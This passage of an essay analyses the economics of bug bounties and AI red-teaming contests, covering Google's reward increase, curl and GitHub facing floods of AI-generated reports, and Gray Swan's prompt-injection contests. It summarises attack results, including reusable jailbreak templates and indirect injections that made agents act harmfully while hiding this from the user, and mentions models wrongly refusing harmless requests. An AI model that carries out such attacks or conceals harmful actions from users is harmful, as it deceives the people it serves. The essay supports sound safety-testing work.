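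The Tier 0 figure is striking but rests on very few bugs, with six over 18 months (0.33 a month) and 20 over the next six months (3.33 a month). Doubling the average reward would roughly triple the number of Tier 0 bugs if the true elasticity is at the bottom of the interval, and multiply it by 33 if it is at the top. The 7.24 figure is therefore too uncertain to plan a budget around, though even the low end of the interval is a strong response.

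The average reward is also an imperfect measure of price. It rose by 76% in the comparison programmes even though Google had not changed their reward tables, presumably because the mix of bugs changed. Using the posted maximum for Tier 0 instead, which rose by 222%, gives an elasticity of about 4.

### Why the evidence is stronger for the top tier

A higher average after July 2024 could reflect growth already under way, so Wang and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the increase and measured the gap between them in July. The gap for all bugs was about 13 a month, but the 95% interval ran from −2.5 to 28.6, so there may have been no jump. The gap for Tier 0 was about two a month, with a p-value of 0.005, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear about once in 200 tries if nothing had changed.

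Results for the other signs of quality were mixed. The number of high-merit bugs did not jump significantly in July, but it began to rise faster, as one would expect if good bugs take months to find. The number of high-severity bugs showed no clear jump or change in trend.

The total number of bugs may also have risen because Google launched a separate programme for its Cloud products in October 2024, which could have drawn researchers by itself. Those products had supplied about 40% of the bugs, and the new programme offered similar rewards. When Wang and colleagues left out all Cloud bugs, the increase in the total disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained.

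Google rewrote the tier descriptions when it changed the prices. The top tier used to cover applications that would let an attacker take over a Google account, and now covers a list of Tier 0 domains and anything with global impact. If reviewers applied the new label more freely, some of the growth would be relabelling, but that wouldn't explain the increase in high-merit bugs, since merit doesn't depend on the tier.

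Based on the averages in the table, Google's monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, but only about $53,000 of the increase went to Tier 0 bugs. Much of the rest was higher pay for bugs that researchers would probably have reported anyway. Divided among only the extra Tier 0 bugs, the whole increase comes to nearly $50,000 each, about three times the average reward for such a bug. That may still be a good price for a flaw that exposes accounts around the world.

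### Who found the extra bugs

Researchers who had taken part before July 2024 found fewer bugs in total afterwards, but more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs. Some drop in the total is normal, because in any six months some people leave or run out of ideas. Over the same period, Tier 2's share of all bugs fell from about 29% to 14%, even though its rewards had risen too. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, in which the relative pay for different tasks affects how people divide their effort. Before the change, breaking into a server behind an ordinary product paid as much as breaking into one behind the most sensitive product, so researchers had little financial reason to prefer the harder target.

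After Google increased its bounties, a few very productive researchers joined, but the number of newcomers did not rise. As before, most people who sent Google a first report never found a valid bug. Hardly any of the productive researchers came from the two comparison programmes, so they probably came from other companies' bounties or from other work.

Other large bounty programmes seem to have kept their rates steady during the study, so Google became more generous relative to its competitors. If every AI developer doubled its rewards at once, each would probably gain less, because they would be bidding for the same small group of skilled testers. Higher rewards may also lead researchers to find bugs sooner that they would have found anyway. Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off in late 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier ones.

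Surveys help explain why money motivates some people and not others. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, asked 56 bug hunters to list what attracts and deters them, then had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors and interviewed 24. To avoid assuming that the steps on a rating scale are equal, they looked only at which of two factors a person rated higher. They gave each factor a worth, π, such that the chance that someone prefers factor *j* to factor *k* is π<sub>j</sub> / (π<sub>j</sub> + π<sub>k</sub>). A factor with three times the worth of another would be preferred in three comparisons out of four.

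Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits for hunters. When they chose between programmes, scope mattered most, because they used it to judge how likely they were to find something. Reputation ranked among the least important motives, which surprised the researchers. The worst problems were with communication, such as programmes that don't reply and disputes over how serious a bug is. A developer that raises its rewards but takes months to answer may therefore lose some of the people it is trying to attract.

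Most of the 159 respondents probably came through invitations to hunters with a public bug report from the first half of 2020, so the survey mainly describes people for whom bounties already worked. It also relies on self-reports, and some hunters may prefer to say that they do it to learn. But Wang and colleagues found that researchers moved toward better-paid targets, which is independent evidence that money matters.

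### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

Google's study counted only vulnerabilities that engineers had confirmed, so it can't show how many worthless reports a larger reward attracts. That mattered less in 2024, before AI tools removed most of the work of writing a convincing report.

If someone values the hour it takes to write a plausible report at $50, then with Google's old top reward of $31,337, sending it is worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.16% chance of winning. Raising the reward to $101,010 lowers that threshold to 0.05%. If software can write the report for $1, the threshold is 0.003% even at the old reward. Lowering the cost of writing reports therefore does far more than Google's increase to encourage people to send reports that are unlikely to win.

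The flood of reports reached curl, a free program for transferring data with billions of installations, before it reached many other projects. From April 2019, curl's bounty program paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of reports turned out to be real, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5%. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, project leader Daniel Stenberg (2026) announced that rewards would stop on January 31 to remove the incentive to send in made-up reports. He also blamed worse work by humans and reporters who tried to twist whatever they had found into a critical vulnerability.

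Stenberg had tried gentler measures. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reported from one of his talks that curl had asked people to declare whether they had used AI. That worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People the project banned could open new accounts.

Money can't be the whole explanation for the rise in reports to curl. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspected that the bounty was a big part of the cause but could not explain why curl was affected more than the others.

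Later events make the bounty's role harder to judge. In March 2026 curl returned to HackerOne without rewards, and Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes both more reports and better ones. According to daily.dev's summary of that post, volume had doubled again and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October the reports were typically accurate, though far too wordy.

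Removing the reward may have driven away people who had been sending in fabrications. But AI tools were also improving quickly and could have raised the quality of reports whether or not curl paid. Reports kept coming without a bounty. In September 2025 curl was receiving three or four a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). For several days in October 2026 it received about ten a day, and Stenberg spent most of a week sorting them (*Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026).

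GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept its bounty but reserved the large rewards for invited participants. For reports from July 27 onward, its public programme pays fixed amounts, and its invite-only programme pays three to four times as much. GitHub (2026) announced the change in July, citing a growing queue of reports and a wish to reduce low-effort and AI-generated ones.

| Severity | Public programme | Invite-only programme | Findings needed to qualify for an invitation |
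|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that GitHub cut public payouts by half or more at every level. Critical findings previously earned $20,000 to over $30,000. Researchers without a track record on HackerOne now get up to four submissions, so a careless report uses up one of their few chances.

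GitHub wrote of its new rules that "you earn more by submitting better". This is mostly true of the prices, since one critical finding pays as much as 40 low ones in the public programme. But seven low findings qualify a researcher for the higher rates just as well as one critical finding does, so someone eager to reach those rates may sensibly start with easy bugs.

Google took a third approach in October 2026, when it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the pause began on October 1 and quotes a company statement blaming automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The programme pays $100 to $31,337 and still accepts reports about Google's supply chain (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI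 Vulnerability Reports*). Google had already warned about invented and trivial bugs in March (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). It has promised an update in early 2027.

Wang and colleagues used this same open-source programme as a comparison because its rewards had hardly changed since 2022. A programme can therefore be flooded with reports even when it hasn't raised its rewards.

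Google and curl describe the reports very differently in the same month. One possible reason is that Google was paying and curl wasn't, so only Google attracted people who submit reports on the chance of a payment. They may also define an invalid report differently. Stenberg complains that AI tools still can't distinguish a bug from a vulnerability, and a real bug that poses no security risk would count as invalid in a programme that pays only for vulnerabilities.

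The problem went beyond a few projects. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false or low-quality. SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also stopped accepting new reports.

However, in 2026 Google raised its maximum reward for breaking into its Pixel phones to $1.5 million and adjusted what it pays for simpler reports (Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M exploits*). The new rules favour flaws that automated tools struggle to detect. SecurityWeek reported that individual payments might fall but that Google expected its total for the year to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

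### When checking costs more than the findings are worth

Suppose a report costs *c* to check and has a probability *p* of being valid. A valid finding is worth *v* to the developer, who pays a bounty *b* for it. On average, the developer gains from a report only if *p* × (*v* − *b*) is more than *c*.

For curl, the average reward, *b*, was about $1,150. Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours or even days and usually involves several people. If it takes four hours of work in total, at an assumed $100 an hour, the cost of checking a report, *c*, is $400. When 15% of reports were valid, curl received about 6.7 reports for each vulnerability, and checking them would have cost roughly $2,700. When 5% were valid, it received 20, and checking them would have cost $8,000, about seven times the reward. Including the reward, a vulnerability would then have to be worth at least $9,150 to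 justify the expense, compared with about $3,800 before.

The same arithmetic applies to raising a bounty. In the invented 40-hour example, a severe finding was worth $50,000 to the developer, who paid the tester $25,000 for it. If each additional report costs $400 to check, the developer loses money unless at least one in 62 contains a new severe finding. Most programmes would struggle to predict whether a raise would meet that standard, because the extra reports come from people who would not otherwise have submitted any.

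Limited staff can matter more than the cost per hour. Ten reports a day, at four hours each, would occupy five people full-time, and curl's security team had seven members in 2025. If a team can handle five reports a day while ten arrive, 150 will be waiting after 30 days. If the team works through the queue in order, a severe report that arrives at that point will wait another month. Reviewing the reports that claim the highest severity first doesn't help much when reporters exaggerate.

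Delay is dangerous because an attacker may find the same flaw. Stenberg (2026) explained in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October, that different people now often run the same AI tools on curl and send in duplicates. An attacker could run those tools too. Stenberg also said that better reports take longer to assess, so they don't necessarily reduce the work, although they make it more useful.

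In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that from October 26 reporters should post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, where anyone can help assess and fix them. The team would handle only high and critical ones in private. More than 90% of recent submissions had fallen below that level, so the change removes most reports from the private queue. It works because minor flaws in curl can safely be made public, but an AI developer would have to be more careful with a jailbreak that unlocks instructions for making a weapon.

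A small submission fee, refunded for valid findings, would also discourage speculative reports. A $20 fee would matter little to someone confident of earning $10,000, but sending 500 speculative reports would cost almost $10,000. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl because international payments and refunds create work, and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

Google is instead steering some researchers toward its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Software can test a proposed fix before a person looks at it, and in January Stenberg wrote that curl's 200 or so automated checks had protected it from bad code contributions in this way. But by October, curl was getting so many AI-assisted contributions that it limited each person to two open ones at a time.

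### From software bugs to AI failures

Skilled people will probably move toward the best-paying targets in AI bounty programs, as they did in Google's. Their clearest response there was to a bug's tier, which depends on the product affected and so leaves little to argue about. An AI developer could do something similar by attaching its top reward to a particular safeguard, as OpenAI does in its biology bounty, instead of rating each finding's severity after it arrives. But an elasticity based on 26 bugs in Google's websites is a poor guide to how many more universal jailbreaks a doubled reward would produce.

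It is usually harder to check whether a reported flaw is real in a model than in a program. One fabricated report that Stenberg showed in the October talk described a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. An engineer can confirm both by reading and running the code. Because a language model's answers vary, its developer has to repeat the test and judge each answer. If the developer runs an attack 20 times and an expert takes five minutes to read each answer, checking one report takes an hour and 40 minutes. But a company that hosts its own model can, unlike curl, compare a transcript with its logs to see whether the conversation took place.

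Rating severity is likely to cause even more trouble. Akgul and colleagues found that bug hunters already dispute severity ratings in software, which has established scales for them. Anthropic's crowdworkers and reviewers agreed only moderately on whether an attack had even succeeded. A developer that raises only its top reward should therefore expect to spend more staff time on appeals.

AI tools have trouble telling a bug from a vulnerability, and a very similar problem arises in testing chatbots. A rude or mistaken answer is a failure, but often one that no attacker could use. Software that generates attacks on chatbots could produce thousands of these failures, each with an accurate transcript, and a developer would still need someone to decide which ones matter. These reports would be harder to reject than one about a function that doesn't exist, because the failures are real.

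Duplicates can also be harder to identify among jailbreaks than among software bugs. Google treats two reports as the same bug if they have the same underlying cause, which engineers can often find in the code. When two jailbreaks use different wording, it may be unclear whether they exploit one weakness or two, so the developer may pay twice for the same discovery or refuse to pay for a new one. Paying for fixes instead of reports is also less promising for AI models, because an outsider can propose a change to open-source code but usually can't retrain a company's model.

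A developer that wants more serious findings could widen its programme's scope before raising its bounties. The bug hunters Akgul and colleagues studied cared most about scope when choosing a programme. Google added AI products to its abuse programme in 2025, and Wang and colleagues report that these products accounted for most of the additional high-merit bugs in the two comparison programmes that year. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from the wider scope, because AI tools were also spreading. Google then gave AI products their own bounty to make scope and rewards clearer to researchers, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That bounty excludes jailbreaks, so its results won't show how testers respond when a company pays more for them.

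## What do prize contests find?

The organiser of a prize contest fixes the total prize money in advance and divides it according to how entrants perform against one another. Extra findings don't increase the total, so when one tester wins more, the others get less. A developer that runs a bounty programme can't know its bill in advance, because twice as many valid findings cost roughly twice as much. Bounties that pay only the first finder also make testers rivals, but a tester who finds a different flaw can usually still earn a reward.

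Under the rules of its 2025 *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the security company Gray Swan set aside $15,000 for the first two weeks, to be split equally among all successful attacks. Each success would earn $5 if testers produced 3,000 of them, but $2.50 if they produced 6,000, even though the attacks would be no less useful to the developers.

### How many people to let in

*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) showed that limiting the number of entrants can be a mistake when a contest's organiser mainly wants the best entry. Economists who studied research contests had recommended such limits, in some cases to two competitors, because each extra entrant lowers everyone else's chance of winning and so gives everyone less reason to work hard. In the paper's example, a research department would rather have 100 bad ideas and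 one outstanding idea than 101 good ones, while a sales department would want the opposite from its salespeople.

In one model of prize contests, the organiser's gain is *w* × (quality of the best entry) + (1 − *w*) × (average quality) − the prize. Open entry can be the best policy when *w* is high, but never when *w* is zero.

Red teaming most resembles what Terwiesch and Xu call a trial-and-error project. The goal is clear, nobody can predict which attempt will work, and entrants see their results before deciding what to submit. If *n* identical entrants compete for a prize *A*, and each attempt costs *c*, each entrant will make *A*(*n* − 1) / (*n*²*c*) attempts. Suppose the prize is $10,000 and an attempt takes an hour that a tester values at $50:

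| Entrants | Hours each | Total hours | Expected winnings each, minus the cost of their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | $2,500 |
| 10 | 18 | 180 | $100 |
| 100 | About 2 | 198 | $1 |

With 100 entrants, each one works about 4% as long as they would with two, but the organiser gets nearly twice as many hours in total for the same prize. Each entrant also expects to gain less as more people enter. If reading the rules and setting up takes $25 worth of each person's time, the contest can support only 20 people, because a 21st would expect to lose money. This limit is the square root of the ratio of the prize to the cost of entry, so the organiser would have to quadruple the prize to double the maximum number of entrants.

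In the model, giving the whole prize to the winner works best if entrants are equally skilled and don't mind risk. Where skill varies, smaller prizes for runners-up can be worth offering because weaker entrants have little hope of coming first. Terwiesch and Xu also find that a prize that grows with the quality of the winning entry can produce better solutions than a fixed one.

Two of the model's assumptions fit red teaming badly. It assumes attempts are independent, but 100 people who learned the same jailbreaks from the same forum will make many of the same attempts. Opening a contest to more people adds variety only if they think differently. The model also measures entries on a single scale, and a second good entry helps the organiser only through its effect on the average. A developer wants to know about every serious weakness, so how the organiser adds up a tester's successes matters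 a great deal.

### Choosing what to count

In 2021, Twitter held a contest to find bias in the program that cropped users' photographs. Judges scored entries partly on the type of harm and the number of people affected, and separate $1,000 prizes went to the most innovative entry and the most widely applicable one. At DEF CON in 2023, about 2,200 people took 50-minute turns testing chatbots and earned points for completing set challenges. Points are easier to award to thousands of people than judges' marks, but 50 minutes leaves little time to investigate anything. A year later, the AI Village switched to written reports, and one tester won a prize for a report on the imaginary Nevada law.

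Gray Swan's month-long contest in 2025 mainly counted successful attacks. For a small contest at DEF CON that August, Gray Swan offered four $250 prizes, with proposed categories that included the most elegant attack and the most creative one. It dropped speed as a main criterion because entrants found the contest through stickers handed out at the conference, and some would get a sticker earlier than others.

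| What earns the prize | Example | A sensible plan for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Number of successes | Gray Swan's main 2025 contest | Reuse a working attack on as many targets as possible |
| First success | $300 bonuses in the same contest | Prepare in advance and start as soon as new targets appear |
| Speed | The tie-breaker in the same contest | Submit at once and don't stop to investigate |
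| Judged severity | Twitter, 2021 | Look for a serious harm and argue the case well |
| Judged originality | Gray Swan at DEF CON, 2025 | Try something unusual, even if it works only once |

An invented scoreboard illustrates how much this choice matters. Three testers attack 40 targets, ten tasks on each of four models.

| | Ada | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 30 | 12 | 5 |
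| Different techniques | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Time to first success | 3 hours | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| Highest severity, out of 10 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Score with 10 extra points per technique | 40 | 52 | 25 |

Ada wins if the organiser counts successes, even though all 30 of hers use the same technique. Ben wins if the organiser rewards speed, and Cara wins if the organiser rewards severity. If each success earns one point and each distinct technique earns another ten, Ben beats Ada by 52 to 40. He beats her with any bonus above six points per technique.

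Changing how Ada works takes a much larger bonus. Suppose she can repeat the trick successfully every ten minutes but needs four hours to find a new technique. In four hours, she would earn 24 points by repeating the trick, or one point plus the bonus by finding a new technique. She should therefore keep repeating the trick unless the bonus exceeds 23 points. A bonus between six and 23 points would give the prize to a more inventive tester, but Ada would still have no reason to look for new techniques.

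Even simple counting gives Ada some reason to look for new techniques, because the first technique failed on ten targets. But that reason becomes strong only after Ada has used up the easy targets.

Contests that award points for originality also need a good way to measure it. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment with two automated attack tools whose developers had tried to vary the attacks by checking for differences in wording. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers retrained copies of a small model on each collection, then attacked the copies in three ways that neither had seen. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed on 11. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups tested.

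Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose tasks where the model was already weak. *PIPETTE* (2026) explains the result with the hypothesis that the more successful tool was applying the same few strategies to more tasks. The wording checks didn't prevent this, because one of the tools could pass them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers instead gave extra reward to successful attacks that used a technique the tool hadn't already found. Human contestants could game a wording check just as easily, so judges should compare techniques, even though that takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement.

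### The 2025 agent contest

Gray Swan ran its main 2025 contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, from 8 March to 6 April. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sponsored it. The targets were AI agents in simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk that had to keep other patients' records private. Gray Swan released new tasks in four weekly waves and hid the models' names. AI judges gave instant verdicts, and testers could appeal to government experts.

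*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models across 44 tasks. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29. Testers got every model to fail at every kind of task they tried on it. The $171,800 prize pool comes to about $2.80 per success, or $86 per participant.

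| Prize | Amount | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|
| Most successes, on weekly and overall leaderboards | $86,000 | 50% |
| Equal share for each success | $45,000 | 26% |
| First to succeed at all of a wave's tasks on one model | $25,800 | 15% |
| Most distinct over-refusals | $10,000 | 6% |
| First success by a new user | $5,000 | 3% |

Three-quarters of the money therefore depended on the number of successes, and none depended on judged severity. Only the prize for over-refusals, where a model wrongly turns down a harmless request, required a tester's submissions to differ meaningfully from one another.

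Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, a page for potential customers, describes the company's testers as "incentivized to find what's novel". The 2025 rules encouraged novelty, but mostly indirectly. On the leaderboards, a second success at the same task on the same model earned nothing, so testers had to move on to another task or model. The $300 bonuses for completing a whole wave on one model gave them a reason to work on tasks where familiar tricks failed. However, testers could reuse a trick on any other pairing of task and model, and 22 models with 44 tasks each would make up to 968 pairings.

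Most attacks were closely tailored to one task and model, but some worked more widely. Zou and colleagues grouped successful attacks by the similarity of their text and found templates that needed only minor changes to work on different tasks and models. One template succeeded at 58% of the tasks tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and at 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers also selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single attack per task made models fail at 20% to 60% of the tasks, and ten attacks brought most models close to 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, were vulnerable too. These figures are high partly because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

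The prizes probably encouraged people to reuse attacks, but the contest results don't show by how much, because nobody ran the contest with a different scoring rule. Anyone with a working attack would be tempted to try it elsewhere. Developers benefit from learning where else it works, but they gain much less from the twentieth person to try it.

### Who finds the attacks that spread

A smaller Gray Swan contest gives a better idea of how much depends on a few people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user.

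The researchers found five groups of near-identical attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios. One participant wrote every attack in the most widely applicable group, which had 63 successes across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The next three groups by number of scenarios also came from one person each, and nine people contributed to the fifth. A contest that attracts hundreds of people may therefore get its most widely applicable findings from a handful of them, just as Anthropic got most of its crowdwork data from about 50 workers.

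On every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, whereas discoveries in HackerOne's bug bounties declined within weeks. A likely reason is that bounty programmes count reports with the same cause as duplicates, while the contest removed only exact copies aimed at the same model and scenario. A tester with a good template could therefore keep scoring without finding another weakness. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the bursts of successes on several models came after testers discovered strategies, which they then reused.

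Some successful attacks were also more informative than others. When the researchers replayed attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, 44% to 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A scoring rule that gives one point for either kind of success steers testers toward the easier model. A contest could instead give each target its own prize pot and split it among everyone who breaks that target. If each pot held $100, testers would earn $2 each for a target that 50 people broke and $50 each for one that two people broke. They would then have a reason to attempt targets that few others can break, although each pot would have to be large enough to justify the extra hours.

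### The $300,000 contest of October 2026

Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, on 20 October 2026 with a prompt injection contest offering $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, this was the company's largest competition yet, with new scenarios each week until 2 November.

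Releasing new scenarios each week keeps latecomers interested, because the early leaders haven't already worked through everything. It also limits the time anyone can spend on a target while it is new. If a contest pays for speed or for being first, a tester with a full-time job is at a disadvantage against one who can start as soon as a scenario appears.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to red team the most advanced models had shrunk. In the company's first contest, in 2024, contestants broke the weakest chatbots within minutes and the strongest usually within about a day. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become harder to attack, and testing an agent takes more technical skill because it involves working with a simulated environment. The Arena's online community had about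 15,000 members, and Fredrikson said that number hadn't fallen, but only because Gray Swan had worked hard to keep them engaged.

The account is plausible, but membership of an online community doesn't show how many people can do the work. Contest participation is ambiguous evidence too. Gray Swan counted 631 participants in 2024, almost 2,000 in the main 2025 contest and 464 in the later one. The prize pool fell in proportion to that last drop, staying at about $86 per participant, so smaller prizes could explain the drop as well as a shortage of skill could. Gray Swan also sells access to its testers, so it benefits if customers believe that such people are rare.

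In Terwiesch and Xu's model, harder targets that take longer to learn would act like a higher cost of entry. If that cost quadrupled, the contest would support half as many people unless the prize quadrupled too. The October prize pool was only about 1.7 times that of the main 2025 contest. Gray Swan is also trying to make learning easier. It runs beginners' challenges between contests and offers certificates that testers can show to others. It may also invite the best performers to work on tests for clients. Such work could be worth more to a skilled tester than a prize, but how well it steers testers will depend on whether Gray Swan chooses them for their scores or for the originality of their attacks.

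The company also runs private contests in which vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without the usual safeguards. Public contests cover only models with safeguards, so their results can't show what those models would do without them.

### What a success rate says about safety

A confirmed success proves that a model can fail in a particular way. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, helped analyse the 464-person contest and considers such results valuable for understanding how robust current models are and for developing better tests. Developers can replay the winning attacks on their next model, as Zou and colleagues did. Repeating each test is worthwhile because attacks that worked once in the later contest often failed when the researchers reran them on the same model.

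In the later contest, the success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading these figures as measures of security in real use. Testers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a criminal usually wouldn't have. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off separate filters that might have blocked attacks. On the other hand, each attack got only one chance to influence the agent.

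The success rate also depends on who takes part. Suppose beginners make 9,000 attempts and succeed 0.5% of the time, while experts make 1,000 and succeed 10% of the time. The overall rate is 1.45%. If a publicity campaign doubles the beginners' attempts, the rate falls to 1%, and the model seems safer although it hasn't changed. Zou and colleagues caution that OpenAI's o3, by contrast, may look worse than it should because it joined their contest late, when testers had presumably built up a stock of working attacks.

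Comparisons between models in the same contest are more reliable, though testers who can choose their targets won't put equal effort into each. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts in the later contest and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000. Gray Swan reduced the problem by disguising the models' names and randomising their order for each participant, and most models attracted a similar number of people. GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body, goes further in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* by moving every participant from one model to the next in 25-minute sessions. This makes the comparison fairer but rules out attacks that take days to develop.

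Failure to break a target is weaker evidence of security than it may seem. Testers found no successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios counted in the later contest's main results. If they had spread their 12,000 attempts evenly, each scenario would have received about 324. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, all 324 would still fail about 4% of the time, so the contest can rule out success rates much above 1% but not a rate of one in 1,000. It is even weaker evidence about how a skilled attacker would do after spending a month on one of those scenarios.

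Testers also cannot win prizes for failures outside the organiser's list of tasks. Feffer and colleagues argue that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal, so its coverage is a design decision. In their simulations, attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. If human testers respond similarly, an organiser could change how often attacks on a model succeed by rewriting the instructions.

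For the same reasons, a developer can't measure progress by comparing one contest with the next. Every model failed at every task in the main 2025 contest, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios in the later one. Better defences may explain much of that difference, but the later contest also had fewer testers, smaller prizes and a stricter definition of success. An organiser could separate these causes by including a previously tested model in each new contest and checking whether its failure rate had changed.

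## Why do people test without pay, and why did Sora's testers revolt?

Most people who enter a red teaming contest win nothing, and some testers aren't offered a prize at all. They attack public models in their spare time, or accept an invitation to use a model before its release and give the developer feedback in return. This work costs developers very little, but developers have less say in what volunteers look for, and volunteers who feel cheated can protest without losing a fee.

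### What volunteers get instead of money

Early access can be valuable. A filmmaker can learn a new video tool months before competitors do, and a researcher can have a paper ready on the day a model comes out. Volunteers may also influence the product, build a reputation, or feel that they are protecting other people from harm.

Ahmad and colleagues, who warned about "picking early winners", write that the unfairness of this head start needs addressing, but they don't propose a remedy. One is hard to find because the head start is part of what attracts unpaid testers. If a developer lets in 20 people, each gets a lead over thousands of rivals who never had a chance to apply. Letting in everyone who asked would remove that lead, but fewer people would then bother to test.

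When a developer compensates a tester with early access instead of a $2,000 fee, it shifts some of the burden from itself to the tester's competitors, who don't have access yet.

### Attacking models for fun

Many people test models without being invited to. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who had been trying to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers started with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included a game designer, a penetration tester, several professors and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

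Some testers worked on companies' red teams, but most tested models in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described sitting down with an idle question and getting trapped for an hour or two. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly. One wanted people to see that a clever opponent could quickly defeat OpenAI's safeguards.

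Many participants also mentioned the social credit for posting something good. One had reached about 100,000 people with a rap song that ChatGPT rewrote in the style of Chaucer. Another hoped someone would hire them to do this for a living.

These motives affect what volunteers look for. Participants played games in which they tried to get a model to suggest crimes, recommend cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead. Such answers make entertaining screenshots, but several participants doubted that the failures that got the most attention, such as offensive language, were the most harmful. One pointed out that a rude answer hardly matters if only the person who provoked it can see it. The same trick is more serious when it makes a social media bot insult someone else.

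Apart from the professionals, most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Most had no organised way of recording their prompts or the model's answers, though many thought they should. A screenshot proves at best that a failure happened once. The DEF CON judges required repeated testing, which few people would do for fun.

But volunteers aren't bound by a programme's scope, so they can investigate hallucinations, prejudice or anything else that bounties tend to leave out. One participant was determined to warn people about prompt injection because nobody had a fix for it, which made some applications unsafe to build. Since bounty rules can favour faults with a clear fix, a volunteer may be more likely than a bounty hunter to raise a problem without one.

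Developers benefit from this work even when they haven't asked for it. A professional red teamer told Inie and colleagues that their team had first tried a method from academic research, then went back to building a set of tools, much as Twitter users were doing. But people who want to misuse a model can also read what those users post. One participant had received a complaint for publicising jailbreaks.

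The interviews probably overstate how much volunteers care about an audience, because the researchers found participants through their public posts and could easily have missed people who quietly email faults to a developer. Models were also much easier to break in early 2023. Attacks on the strongest models now take more skill, so a curious volunteer is likely to find less in an afternoon.

### Who can't afford to volunteer

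At the $90 median hourly rate for advertised red teaming jobs, 40 hours of unpaid testing costs a qualified tester $3,600 in lost earnings. Freelancers may need that income for rent, while people with salaries may give up only evenings and weekends. Academics can sometimes count the work as research, so their university in effect pays for it.

Half of Inie and colleagues' participants reported a postgraduate degree, including eight with a doctorate. The researchers approached 12 people who weren't men, and only four agreed to an interview. The researchers suggest that there may be few women because women are less interested, on average, in tinkering with technology, but they leave this for others to test. Women may also have less free time, or expect more abuse if they post their results. The sample wasn't meant to be representative, so it can't show how large the gap is among unpaid testers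 in general.

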